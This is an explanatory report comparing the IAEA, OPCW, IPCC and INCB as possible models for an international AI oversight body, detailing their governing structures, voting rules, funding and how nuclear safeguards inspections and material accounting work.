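# International expert bodies for AI modelled on nuclear, chemical, biological and climate institutions

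## What an international body of experts is and what powers it can hold

Governments have set up a few permanent international organisations to deal with technologies and hazards that no country can manage alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that civilian nuclear programmes do not supply weapons programmes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague verifies a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports on climate science but does not carry out inspections. All of them depend on specialists, and people often group them as international expert bodies, but the specialists' legal powers differ widely. Some treaties against grave dangers have no inspectors. The best-known example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans an entire class of weapons.

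### Treaties, parties and organs

The IAEA and the OPCW both rest on treaties, though the IAEA's is called a statute and the OPCW's a convention. A treaty is a written agreement, usually between states, that creates rights and duties under international law. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, states use "convention", "protocol", "charter" and several other names for instruments to which basically the same rules apply. A document called a "declaration" may not be a treaty, since negotiators often choose that title to show that they are stating aspirations, not accepting legal obligations.

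A government that signs a treaty has usually not yet agreed to be bound by it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing shows that the state is willing to continue the process. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* notes that signing also obliges the state not to do anything in the meantime that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the later act by which the state consents to be bound. The government can use the time between the two to win approval at home and pass any legislation the treaty needs. A state that never signed can often join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

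Even then, the treaty may not yet be in force, because negotiators normally set a threshold for its entry into force. The IAEA's Statute required eighteen ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a state party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force.

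The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, which sets up the OPCW, shows how the remaining parts fit together. A country that ratifies the convention becomes a state party and automatically a member of the OPCW, and the other members cannot expel it. It receives one seat and one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year, and the right to serve in rotation on the 41-state Executive Council. Government delegates make the OPCW's binding decisions in these two governing bodies. The country also pays a share of the costs, on a scale adapted from the United Nations' budget scale.

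The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) spends most of its money on the work of its Technical Secretariat, the permanent professional staff led by a Director-General. The secretariat includes an Inspectorate, whose inspectors have a legal right to visit sites and check what states have declared. These checks are part of verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its obligations. If the secretariat has a doubt that it cannot resolve with the country concerned, it must inform the Executive Council, and governments then decide what to do.

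### Four powers

States can give an international body one or more of four powers: to advise, to set standards, to inspect, and to own or operate the technology. The IAEA's Statute gives it some form of all four.

An advisory body collects knowledge and reports it, and governments are free to ignore its reports. An assessment panel such as the IPCC does only this. The IAEA does this alongside other work. Its members have charged it with assembling information on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and making it available to them all, but their own obligation to contribute is weak. Under the IAEA's Statute, each member "should" provide whatever information it judges helpful, but the only information it "shall" provide is the scientific results of projects that the Agency assisted.

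Setting standards is a stronger power, but how strong depends on whom the standards bind. The Agency may establish or adopt safety standards to protect health and reduce danger to life and property. It applies them to its own operations and to operations that use materials, equipment or information it has supplied. It applies them elsewhere only if a state asks. The same standard can therefore be an obligation for a research reactor that runs on fuel from the Agency and a recommendation for one that buys its fuel elsewhere.

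Most people who invoke the IAEA have inspection in mind. Where this power applies, the Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves the relevant material or equipment. This access is limited to what they need to account for nuclear material and establish that nobody is using it for military ends. The Agency may also examine a reactor's design and require its operators to keep records. The host government may send escorts, as long as the escorts do not delay the inspectors.

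These rights are strong, but they depend on consent. The Statute limits them to the Agency's own projects and to arrangements whose parties have asked for safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection for civilian nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts how the OPCW verifies compliance. The OPCW must use the least intrusive methods that still achieve its objectives on time, request only the information it needs, and protect the civil and military secrets its staff learn.

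The earliest serious idea for controlling nuclear technology was to have an international body own or operate it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes the American proposals made after the Second World War, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan. Nations would have surrendered the technology to an international organisation, which would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused, and one study Hatz reviews attributes the refusal to a suspicion that the plan would cement American dominance.

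The IAEA's founders kept a much smaller version of the idea. The Agency may acquire plant and equipment when those otherwise available to it are inadequate. It may also store nuclear material that members hand over, and must spread its stores geographically so that no country or region holds a large concentration. But members decide how much to hand over, if anything, so the Agency does not have a monopoly.

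Of the four powers, inspection and binding standard-setting are regulatory in the strict sense, because a regulator makes rules that others must follow or checks that they follow them. Non-binding standards are closer to detailed advice, which is not regulation however influential it is. Ownership is an alternative to regulation, because the body runs the dangerous activity itself and has nobody else to supervise. The Statute's drafters evidently saw that such a body would itself need checking. They also gave the Agency's inspectors the job of checking whether the Agency was obeying its own safety rules and guarding its own material against military use.

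International inspectors mostly lack the power to punish that national regulators usually have. Under the IAEA's Statute, its Board of Governors can suspend assistance and call for the return of materials, and its General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can suspend a persistent violator's privileges. These measures only take away the privileges of membership and nuclear assistance, whether the assistance comes from the Agency or from another member. Against a state that can do without both, the main recourse is referral, which means reporting the breach to a higher political organ, usually the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, slightly overstates these limits in its claim that the IAEA has no authority to take action directly and simply provides information to the Security Council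 and to member states.

### Where the experts sit

How much say experts have in a body depends on how they join it, as well as on the body's powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for three ways of joining.

Some experts are staff. The Director-General must put competence, efficiency and integrity first when hiring inspectors and other professionals, and may recruit only citizens of states parties. Staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and each state party undertakes not to try to influence them. The IAEA's Statute has nearly identical clauses. These staff have real powers, such as entering a factory, but they exercise them under a chief whom governments appoint.

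Others are independent members, such as those on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. They are appointed for their expertise in a relevant science and serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries. States have some influence over who is appointed, since the Director-General consults them first and they may submit lists of names. The board advises the Director-General on science and technology, and through the Director-General it advises the governing bodies and the states parties. It has no vote in the organisation's decisions and no right to carry out inspections.

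The third route is the national delegation. Each state has one representative in the Conference, who may bring alternates and advisers. A chemist advising a delegation may know as much as any inspector, but their role is to help their government make its case.

The route matters because only states can vote in either organisation. The experts closest to a decision advise a delegation that speaks for its government. Experts who are free of government instructions can inform the decision but cannot make it. Anyone who proposes to place a technology under "independent experts" has to choose among these positions, and neither treaty offers one with both independence and a vote in the governing bodies.

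### Whether the treaty or the body comes first

In the nuclear case, states created the international body before they agreed on the general rules it would check. The IAEA's Statute opened for signature in October 1956, and the Agency came into being in 1957. Its task was to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to ensure, so far as it could, that its own assistance served no military purpose. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the general agreement against the spread of these weapons, followed in 1968.

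Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), requires non-nuclear parties to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. These parties are the states that had not built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This made safeguards, which the Agency had offered on request, obligatory for them. States did not need to found a second inspectorate, because the Agency's 1956 Statute already allowed it to apply safeguards to any "bilateral or multilateral arrangement" whose parties asked for them.

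Because of this sequence, ratifying the NPT does not automatically bring a state under inspection. The state must also conclude an agreement with the IAEA, alone or together with other states, and the treaty sets deadlines for doing so. The original parties had to begin talks within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. A state can also belong to the IAEA without being party to the treaty, or the reverse. Article III does not require the parties that already had nuclear weapons to accept inspection.

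The OPCW has a simpler origin. Its members created it in the convention it implements, which came into force in 1997. By ratifying the convention, a country becomes at once a party to the ban, a member of the organisation and subject to its verification. The negotiators could learn from the older IAEA, and Wasil and colleagues describe the OPCW as modelled on it.

A body set up before states are ready for binding obligations can recruit staff and develop its methods early, but until states are ready, its inspectors can go only where they are invited, as was the case for the IAEA for more than a decade. A body created by a treaty has its full mandate from the first day, but it cannot exist until negotiations on the whole treaty succeed.

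### Why AI governance looks to these precedents

People concerned with AI have turned to these institutions because AI, like nuclear technology, has both civilian and military uses, and because many of them expect its worst risks to affect whole societies. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and finds that nuclear models appear to dominate proposals on global catastrophic risk. The idea of an "IAEA for AI" spread in 2023, when OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for "something like an IAEA" and, as SBS reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea but said that "only member states can create it". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the comparison at a summit in India in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By then the United Nations had a scientific panel to advise on AI,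 but no inspectorate. In November 2026 Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The comparison has had critics from the start. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) object that nuclear weapons require special materials that inspectors can detect even in tiny traces, whereas AI is essentially software, and they would prefer a body modelled on the IPCC.

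Much of this disagreement is about which power the body would have, since inspections like the IAEA's require very different things of states than reports like the IPCC's. The question is which of the four powers, if any, an international body could usefully hold over AI, and whether the conditions that allowed the existing bodies to work, where they have worked, also exist for AI.

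## Who sits on the governing bodies and where experts have a say

The IAEA's inspectors answer to a Director General, who answers to a Board of Governors of 35 states. The OPCW has much the same chain of command. In both organisations, specialists establish the facts, and government delegates decide whether the facts amount to a breach and how to respond. States have occasionally arranged things differently, as in the drug treaties, under which thirteen individuals serving in a personal capacity judge how well governments keep their obligations.

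### How the IAEA fills its Board

Every member of the IAEA sends one delegate to the General Conference, which meets once a year, and each delegate has one vote. Most questions need a simple majority of those present and voting, but financial decisions, amendments to the Statute and the suspension of a member need two thirds. The Conference admits new members, confirms the Director General and approves the budget. If it rejects a budget, it returns the draft to the Board with comments, and the Board submits another. On most other matters the Conference can only discuss and recommend, and under the Statute the Board runs the Agency.

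States join the 35-member Board in one of two ways. At least sixty days before each Conference, the outgoing Board designates the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes the production of raw materials such as uranium. It then adds the most advanced state from any of eight listed areas of the world not represented among the ten. Wasil and colleagues count thirteen states designated this way in practice. They serve for one year, and the next Board can designate them again.

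The Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. Five of these seats go to Latin America, four each to Western Europe and Africa, three to Eastern Europe, two to the Middle East and South Asia, one to South East Asia and the Pacific, and one to the Far East. The last two are not tied to a single area. Most elected members must sit out a term before running again, so they change more often than the designated states, which tend to keep their seats.

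About half the elected seats fall vacant each year. In September 2026 the Conference elected Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia and Sweden, according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026). Several of these countries, including New Zealand and Kuwait, have no nuclear power stations. The Statute does not require governors to know anything about nuclear technology. They represent their governments and rely on advisers and the Agency's staff for technical knowledge.

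Each governor has one vote, and most decisions, including a finding that a state has broken its obligations, need only a simple majority of those voting. Setting the amount of the budget takes a two-thirds majority. Wasil and colleagues note that choosing the Director General does too, and the Conference must then approve the choice. The Director General serves a four-year term, and the Statute does not limit the number of terms. Sigvard Eklund of Sweden held the post from 1961 to 1981. The Director General appoints the inspectors and other staff but works under what the Statute calls the Board's "authority" and "control".

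### Seventy years of argument over seats

In the 1950s, Israel's government complained that no other major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method" as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, uses the Agency's archives to trace how this method came about. Twelve states negotiated the draft Statute in Washington in 1956, and many others sent written comments. Belgium, then a principal producer of nuclear raw materials, argued that producers should be guaranteed seats because the Agency could not exist without their contributions. India's delegate feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" the world had known. Egypt suggested that countries claiming nuclear superiority should have to prove it.

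The compromise was a Board of 23, with 13 designated seats and 10 elected ones. Later amendments raised the total to 35, and the whole net increase went to elected members. The designated states began with a majority but now hold a little over a third of the votes, so they can no longer pass a decision by themselves. They still have the advantage of near-permanent membership.

The original Statute treated Africa and the Middle East as a single area with one guaranteed elected seat. South Africa's delegation later described an unwritten understanding that they would get a second, but the area's second candidate lost the first election, in 1957. In 1961 the Conference agreed to add two elected seats to guarantee the area three, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African country. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part in its meetings without a vote, which a few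 governors called "second-class membership".

That amendment took effect in 1963, and a second enlargement followed in 1973. A third has been pending since 1999. Two thirds of all members must accept an amendment, and membership has grown faster than the number of acceptances. Mayhew puts the threshold at 96 states in 2007 and 120 in 2025, by which time 68 had accepted. New acceptances have averaged fewer than two a year. At that rate, the remaining 52 would take more than 25 years, even if no other country joined the Agency.

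The 1999 amendment also requires a list assigning every member to an area, and the Conference must confirm that list by a 90 per cent majority. The Board has never adopted such a list. This matters because the area groups decide for themselves whom to admit, and a state outside all of them cannot stand for an elected seat. Kazakhstan tried for about thirty years to join a group, and the Far East group admitted it only after it threatened to contest that group's seat at the 2025 Conference. Twelve members still belong to no group.

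Wasil and colleagues expect an AI institution to face the same tension between the leading powers and everyone else. The IAEA's experience suggests that the founders' division of seats will be hard to change once the institution has many members.

### What the OPCW copied and what it changed

The Chemical Weapons Convention clearly draws on the IAEA's Statute. The OPCW's conference, council and secretariat match the IAEA's organs, and its Director-General also has a four-year term. Under both texts, the organisation is to recruit from as many countries as possible and keep its permanent staff small, and a member loses its vote once it owes two years' dues.

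The main change from the IAEA was that the Chemical Weapons Convention made the plenary body, the Conference of the States Parties, the principal organ. In a debate Mayhew recounts, a British delegate described the IAEA's Board as "the Agency's highest policy-making body". Under the Convention, the Conference elects every member of the Executive Council, so an outgoing council doesn't choose its successors. The Conference also appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation, may issue guidelines to both the Council and the secretariat, and can take its own measures against a violation.

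Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the states of each region choose their own members of the Executive Council. As a rule, they give a set number of their seats to the countries in the region with the most significant chemical industries.

| Region | Seats on the Executive Council | Of these, for leading chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
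| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western European and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Asia or Latin America and the Caribbean, in turn | 1 | none |

Sixteen of the 41 seats thus go to industrial leaders, a slightly larger share than the IAEA's designated states hold. But under the convention they are identified from internationally reported and published data, which partly addresses Egypt's old complaint. All Council members also serve the same two-year term.

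The OPCW's voting rules are also stricter than the IAEA's. The Conference has to seek consensus on matters of substance. If it fails, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries again to reach consensus. If that fails too, the Conference can decide by two thirds of those voting. The Council needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes out of 41, regardless of how many attend. An abstention in the Council therefore has the same effect as a vote against, while at the IAEA it lowers the number of votes needed to win. A motion with 20 votes in favour, 5 against and 16 abstentions would pass under the IAEA's rule but fail in the OPCW's Council.

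The newer design gives experts somewhat more say. The Conference must review scientific developments that could affect the convention, and about every five years it holds a special session for a wider review, which must take those developments into account. There is also a Scientific Advisory Board, which has no counterpart in the IAEA's Statute. The Director-General may also set up temporary groups of scientists to advise on a particular problem.

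The convention limits the Director-General to two terms, so nobody can hold the post for decades or has to worry about reappointment during the second term. Even so, the ban on influencing international staff is hard to enforce against a determined majority. In April 2002, after a campaign by the United States, a special session of the Conference dismissed the first Director-General, José Bustani of Brazil, early in his second term. Forty-eight states voted for the dismissal, seven voted against and 43 abstained. This met the Conference's requirement of two thirds of those voting, though fewer than half of the states taking part supported it. The administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment complaints from OPCW staff, later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded damages, but Bustani did not return to the post.

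### Staff, budgets and who pays

The IAEA is much larger than the OPCW. In the mid-2020s its regular budget was a little over €400 million a year, and it employed about 2,500 people, a few hundred of them inspectors. The OPCW has around 500 staff and an annual budget of €83 million (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Both budgets are small for worldwide verification, and the IAEA's must also cover its work on nuclear power, medicine and safety.

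The IAEA and the OPCW both charge their members on scales based on the United Nations scale, under which rich countries pay most. IAEA members share the cost of safeguards, except for what the agency can recover under particular agreements, so a country with no reactors helps to pay for inspections in countries that have many. States that receive materials or equipment from the IAEA pay for them separately, and members can also make voluntary contributions. But under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that owns chemical weapons must pay for their destruction and normally for the OPCW's verification of it.

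A contribution scale weighted towards rich countries makes an organisation depend heavily on a few payers. In November 2026 the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that a quarter of the year's budget was missing. Deutsch reports that the main cause was that the United States, the largest payer, had not paid its 2026 contribution in full. Dallafior told staff that operations would pause in December, and the organisation faced possibly having to suspend its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria. A month earlier, Koblentz (2026) had warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

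The formal penalty is slow to take effect, because a state does not lose its vote just for missing one year's payment. A government would need 27 others to agree to halt the same work through the Executive Council. The largest payer can come close to halting it alone by withholding its dues, and neither treaty gives the staff any means of collecting the money.

### Thirteen individuals who supervise governments

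The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), also in Vienna, oversees treaties that confine narcotic drugs to medical and scientific use. It does not deal with catastrophic risk, but its members are specialists who take no instructions from governments and make the body's decisions themselves. No expert in the IAEA or the OPCW holds such a position.

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) gets its powers chiefly from the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, strengthened by a 1972 protocol. The UN's Economic and Social Council, which has 54 member states, elects the board's thirteen members for five-year terms and can re-elect them. It chooses three from a World Health Organization list of people with medical, pharmacological or pharmaceutical experience, and ten from a list of government nominees. Under the treaty, members should be people who will command general confidence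 by their "competence, impartiality and disinterestedness", and they may not hold any position liable to impair their impartiality. The Council can dismiss a member only if at least nine INCB members vote to recommend it.

The INCB mostly checks figures that governments submit. Each government estimates how much morphine, codeine and other controlled drugs its country will need in the coming year, and later reports what the country made, imported and consumed. The INCB can ask for explanations. If a government sends no estimate, the INCB sets one, and if it disagrees with a government's estimate, it can publish its own. The estimates cap what the country may lawfully manufacture and import, and other parties may not knowingly allow exports above the cap. The thirteen individuals on the INCB can therefore restrict a country's trade in these drugs without a vote by any government.

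When the INCB has reason to think that a country is seriously endangering the aims of the convention, it can open consultations, ask for an explanation and call for remedies. If that fails, it may alert the other parties and the UN's political organs. As a last resort, it may recommend that other countries stop exporting drugs to that country, importing them from it, or both.

These powers are limited. The INCB has no inspectors with a right of entry, so it relies on statistics that governments supply and visits that they agree to. Its call for an embargo is only a recommendation, and an awkward one to make because halting legal exports would first harm patients who need the medicines. Governments also retain indirect control because they nominate most of the candidates, elect all the members and pay for the work through the United Nations, whose Secretary-General supplies the staff.

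### One discrepancy under three designs

The difference between the designs is clearest when a country's figures do not add up. For example, a nuclear plant might be unable to account for some of its plutonium, a chemical factory might hold more of a controlled substance than its government declared, or a health ministry might have imported far more morphine than its hospitals used.

The IAEA's inspectors would report non-compliance at the plutonium plant to the Director General, whom the Statute requires to pass the report to the Board. This gives the experts real influence, because the Director General cannot lawfully withhold a finding. But the Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred. If twelve governors voted yes, eleven voted no and twelve abstained, the Board would find non-compliance. It would then call on the state to remedy it, and would have to report the case to all members,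 the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

The doubt about the chemical factory would reach the Executive Council only if the OPCW's secretariat could not settle it with the government. The Council would then consult the government itself and could set a deadline for a remedy. After that, it could inform all the states parties, take the matter to the Conference or recommend measures. It would go directly to the Security Council and the General Assembly only in a case of "particular gravity and urgency". Each substantive step requires 28 votes, so twelve would not be enough. The Executive Council has a similar role when one state accuses another. OPCW's *Executive Council* describes it as the "primary focal point" for concerns over investigations of alleged use and over challenge inspections, which one state party requests on another's territory.

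The morphine case would go to the INCB, whose members would question the ministry themselves. The government could send someone to the meeting on its case, but would have no vote. In the other two bodies, the accused state might well sit on the council that judges it, and neither founding text bars it from voting. Nine of the INCB's thirteen members would have to agree before it took formal measures. If the INCB published a decision, it would have to include any minority views and, on request, the government's reply.

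### Who should make the judgment

The obvious argument for letting experts decide is their competence. Judging whether missing plutonium points to theft or to ordinary measurement error requires knowledge of statistics and plant engineering, which a diplomat's instructions from home do not provide. Independence may matter more, because a governor whose country sells reactors to the accused state, or relies on it for defence, has a reason to accept measurement error as the explanation even when an independent specialist would conclude that material had been diverted.

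Both arguments are strongest on the question of fact. They are weaker on how to respond to a violation, because only governments can impose sanctions or, in the extreme case, take military action, and they have to answer for those decisions at home. A panel of scientists that ordered an embargo would depend on the same governments to impose it. States also have to consent to inspection, and many would be slower to open their plants if foreign specialists could condemn them without appeal. Governments gave the INCB unusual independence, but its harshest measure is a recommendation about trade in medicines, and it is doubtful that they would accept as much independence in a body dealing with weapons.

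The IAEA's form of state control weakens the argument that government delegates have more legitimacy than experts. Delegates can claim to speak for their peoples, as experts cannot, but most member states are off the Board at any given time. Twelve cannot stand for its elected seats at all, while some governments have held designated seats almost without a break. Iran has attacked this "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" at the General Conference since 2015. Iran has its own reasons for disliking the Board, but the description is fair.

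Funding gives states an advantage under any of these constitutions. Even a body run entirely by experts would need somebody to pay its inspectors, and the OPCW's difficulties in 2026 show how much influence one large contributor can have without winning a vote.

Having experts decide and publish what happened, and governments decide what to do about it, would answer most of the objections on both sides. The existing inspectorates come close to this. Their staff gather the evidence, but under the IAEA's Statute the Board makes the formal finding and informs the other members. The INCB, by contrast, may publish its own conclusions about a government even if that government objects. Giving inspectors the same right would leave every decision about sanctions with states, but it would make it much harder for a friendly majority to keep an unwelcome finding secret. Governments might well refuse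 for that reason.

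## How nuclear and chemical inspectors check that states comply

Inspectors have to find something to report before governments can vote on a breach. At both the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, the state first declares what it has, and inspectors check that declaration against what they can measure and see. Nuclear inspectors have the easier job, because every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Chemical inspectors deal with a huge industry that makes mostly harmless products, sometimes from ingredients that can also be used to make poisons. They measure less and rely more on judging whether a plant is what its owner claims.

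### What a state puts under safeguards

The NPT requires its non-nuclear-weapon parties to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The standard text covers all "source or special fissionable material" in peaceful use, whether on the state's territory or under its control elsewhere. Source material is natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Special fissionable material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The agreement does not cover uranium ore, and it lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine fuel, once it has made arrangements with the IAEA.

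In mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). A few are narrower than the rest. The five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the NPT choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular plants and materials.

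States with little or no nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol to their safeguards agreement, which suspends most routine safeguards. The original version freed the state from sending a first inventory and suspended the Agency's right to verify, so inspectors had no way to check whether the state still qualified. The Board changed the text in 2005, but 13 states still had the old version twenty years later.

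### From declaration to inspection

The state must send preliminary information about each plant as soon as it decides to build it, and later a full description of the layout, the equipment and the route nuclear material will take through the building. Inspectors visit to compare the plant with this description. They then divide the plant into material balance areas, which are zones small enough for someone to measure all the nuclear material that goes in and out.

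The operator keeps a running account for each zone and, usually once a year, stops to count and measure the whole stock. The state then sends the Agency an itemised list of the results. According to Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, the list includes the type, quantity, form and exact location of the material, with any changes since the last list.

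Inspectors arrive during this stocktaking or soon after it. They check the operator's arithmetic, count the items and weigh containers. They also hold radiation detectors against a random selection and send small samples to a laboratory. The number of items they test depends on what a theft would yield. In the IAEA's example for fresh reactor fuel, inspectors count every item but test only enough to have a 50% chance of catching a gross defect, such as a fuel assembly missing most of its uranium.

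These procedures are designed for the possibility that the operator may be cheating with the government's help. The Agency's list of concealment methods includes dummy fuel assemblies, exaggerated figures for waste, and material borrowed from another plant for the inspection. Inspectors can counter such borrowing by visiting both plants at once, or by sealing one stock while they count the other.

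### The significant quantity and the balance

The Agency uses the significant quantity to judge how much missing material should worry an inspector. This is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. The figure allows for unavoidable losses in manufacturing, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

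Inspectors also need to notice missing material before the state can turn it into a weapon. The Agency's detection goals roughly follow its estimates of how long it would take to convert the material into metal weapon parts (Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
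|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, fresh | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The Agency can relax these deadlines for states in which it has found no sign of hidden activities.

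To learn whether anything is missing, inspectors compare what should be in a zone with what is there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts here include anything the plant produces, and shipments include measured waste. According to the Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, the result should be zero if the plant handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. Plants that handle powders and liquids should expect a nonzero result, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error.

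A plant might open the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg, ship 7,900 kg and find 560 kg at the closing count. It should have 600 kg, so 40 kg, or five significant quantities, is unaccounted for. But if the plant's measurements have an overall error of 1% of what it handles, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If 80 kg is one standard deviation, a plant that diverted nothing would still show a shortfall of at least 40 kg about three years in ten. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, to produce a similar amount, 8 tons a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building an irresistible terrorist target, experts say*.

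Inspectors have to choose how large a shortfall should trigger an alarm. Lyman, a long-standing critic of plutonium fuel, describes guidelines from the 1970s that accept a false alarm 5% of the time. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 80 kg, that puts the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A diversion would have to be 3.29 standard deviations, or 263 kg, to have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm. That is 33 significant quantities. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached a similar figure for Rokkasho, 246 kg, in a 1990 paper that Lyman revisits. Diverting 8 kg, one significant quantity, would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

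This calculation is pessimistic partly because it treats the 1% as an error in the yearly total. If the plant measured its plutonium in a hundred equal batches, each with an independent error of 1%, most of the errors would cancel out and the uncertainty would fall to 8 kg. Real errors cancel less well, because a badly calibrated tank is wrong in the same direction every time. Even if the errors were fully independent, inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion only if it reached about 26 kg.

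Balancing the plutonium accounts every month makes a large, sudden theft easier to detect, because the measurement error on a month's plutonium is smaller than on a longer period's. It helps much less against gradual theft. An early study in the records of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that inspectors could detect sudden diversions at plants handling up to about 1,500 kg of plutonium a year. It found that they would miss slow diversions from a plant of that size unless its builders added features to help detect them, and that plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg a year would need further measures.

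Accounting has also fallen short at working plants. At a Japanese plant in Tokai that made fuel from plutonium, powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the amount of plutonium unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg. The instruments for measuring powder inside the equipment had an error of about 15%, or some 10 kg, so even if all the missing plutonium was stuck there, the Agency could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and in 1996 announced that it had brought the figure below 10 kg. Lyman's examples are old and instruments have improved, but the statistical problem grows with the size of the plant.

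### Why accounting needs seals and cameras

Accounting has weaknesses besides measurement error. A yearly balance comes too late for a material that takes a week or two to convert, and it doesn't show where missing plutonium went. Agreements therefore supplement accounting with containment (walls, containers and seals that would show tampering) and surveillance, mostly by camera.

A seal shows inspectors whether anyone has opened a container, though it can't stop them from doing so. If the seal is intact, inspectors can rely on the last measurement of the contents instead of taking a new one. Cameras cover the places where material could leave, such as the hatch above a spent-fuel pond. If a large object moves at an undeclared time, inspectors ask about it even if the annual balance is zero. A broken seal might reveal an 8 kg loss that is too small to distinguish from measurement error at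 a large plant.

In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Many devices send their data to Vienna, and in Ukraine they have monitored plants that inspectors could not easily reach during the war. Software now does some of the tedious review of camera images, and by mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning analysis at seven Canadian facilities.

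Seals and cameras work best on material that stays in one place. In a reprocessing plant, plutonium flows through pipes and tanks that inspectors cannot seal, so they install their own monitors on the process and take samples. A camera also covers only the routes that its installers thought of, and if it fails, inspectors may have to measure the whole stock again to confirm that none is missing. Neither seals nor cameras can find a plant that the state never declared.

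### What the Additional Protocol added

That gap became clear in 1991, when inspectors sent to Iraq after the Gulf War found a large secret enrichment programme. Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, which in principle covered all its nuclear material, and the Agency had regularly inspected the material Iraq declared, some of it at the same site as undeclared work. But inspectors mostly visited agreed points in declared plants and had few routine ways to look for anything else.

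In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can accept on top of its safeguards agreement. Besides its nuclear material, the state then declares its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, manufacture of centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment and plans for the next ten years. The UK government (2018), for example, agreed in its protocol to report exports to non-nuclear-weapon states of more than ten tonnes of unrefined uranium a year, an amount that contains roughly one significant quantity.

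The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". They can visit any building on a nuclear site, or another declared location such as a mine or a factory, normally with 24 hours' notice, though the notice can be two hours if they are already at the nuclear site. Elsewhere in the country, they can ask to take environmental samples, typically by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Laboratories can measure the enrichment of single uranium particles on the cloth, so it is hard to clean a room well enough to hide that it once held highly enriched uranium.

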